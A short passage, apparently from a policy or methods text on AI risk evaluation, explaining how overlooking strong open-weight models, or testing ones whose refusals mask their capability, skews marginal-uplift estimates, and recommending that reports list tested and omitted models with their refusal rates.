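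A team with incomplete information is likely to set the moving reference too low, because it will overlook a strong open-weight model or test one whose refusals hide what it can do. The new model's marginal uplift then looks too large, which makes a developer more cautious about publishing weights. The same mistake is dangerous for a government deciding whether open-weight models already call for stronger defenses, because it makes those models look less capable than they are. A report should therefore list the open-weight models the team tested, the ones it knew about but left out, and how often each tested model refused to answer.
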